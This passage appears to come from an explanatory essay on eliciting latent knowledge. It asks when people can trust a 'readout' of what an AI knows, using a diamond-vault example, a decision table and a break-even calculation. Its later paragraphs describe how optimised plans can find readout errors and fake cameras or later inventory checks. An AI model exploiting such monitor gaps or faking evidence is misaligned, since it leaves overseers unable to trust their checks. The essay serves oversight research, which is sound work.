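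Finally, a readout could give no answer whenever the question has no clear meaning, and an AI could choose only plans for which the answer is a clear "yes". This would avoid many puzzles about what counts as the same diamond. But recognising an unclear case may require some knowledge of people's aims. Someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't think to mark the dog's case as unclear.

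None of the replies makes it safe to treat a readout's answers as new labels. Unless people verify the answers independently, one mistake can spread through every later round.

### Choosing when to rely on it

How much evidence people need depends on the case and what they will do with the answer. The table shows how four considerations apply to different questions.

| Question | Distance from checked cases | Did a search select it? | Cost of a wrong answer | When the truth emerges | Reasonable use |
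|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this field need water? | Small | No | Some water or part of a crop | The same day, by digging | Rely on it, with spot checks |
| How strong will this record storm be? | Large | No | Lives | Within days | Use it to add a warning, not to cancel one |
| Will this plan protect the diamond? | Unknown | Yes | The diamond | Perhaps never | Don't rely on it alone |
| Will people in a century be glad of this choice? | Very large | Possibly | Very large | In a century | Use it to suggest reasons that people can check |

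It is hard to measure how far a new case is from the ones people could check. A detector can measure how unusual the simulator's state is, but a real diamond in an odd position might look more unusual than a good fake. A better guide is how the readout performs on types of scenario that testers left out when they fitted it. If it recognised tunnel thefts without having seen any, it has some chance of recognising another new way into the building. That result is much weaker evidence that it would recognise an attack on the camera's transistors.

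A readout is riskier to use on plans that a search has selected, because the search can find the rare cases where the readout is wrong. People can reduce this risk by searching fewer plans, or by keeping a separate readout that no search has used and consulting it only at the end.

The more an error would cost, the more reliable the readout has to be. Suppose the owner of a $1 million diamond can pay $1,000 a night for an extra guard who would certainly prevent its loss. Relying on the readout instead makes sense only if the chance that a "safe" reading is wrong is below 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%. Even where the readout can be checked, supporting that figure would take about 3,000 independent cases without an error. If the diamond were worth $10,000, the chance of error would only have to be below 10%.

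Whether to rely on a prediction also depends on the direction of the likely error. GraphCast tends to underestimate how extreme record-breaking weather will be, so a forecaster has more reason to act on a prediction of a severe storm than to be reassured by a prediction of a moderate one.

If the truth will emerge soon, people can start with small decisions, record the readout's answers in advance and stop using it if it fails. This doesn't help if the first failure would be a disaster. A detector that raises an alarm may not help either. ARC points out that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some situations, and that people may be unable to judge the case the detector flagged. Later evidence can also be faked. A plan that fakes tonight's inventory may fake tomorrow's as well, so the later check has to use something the plan couldn't have altered.
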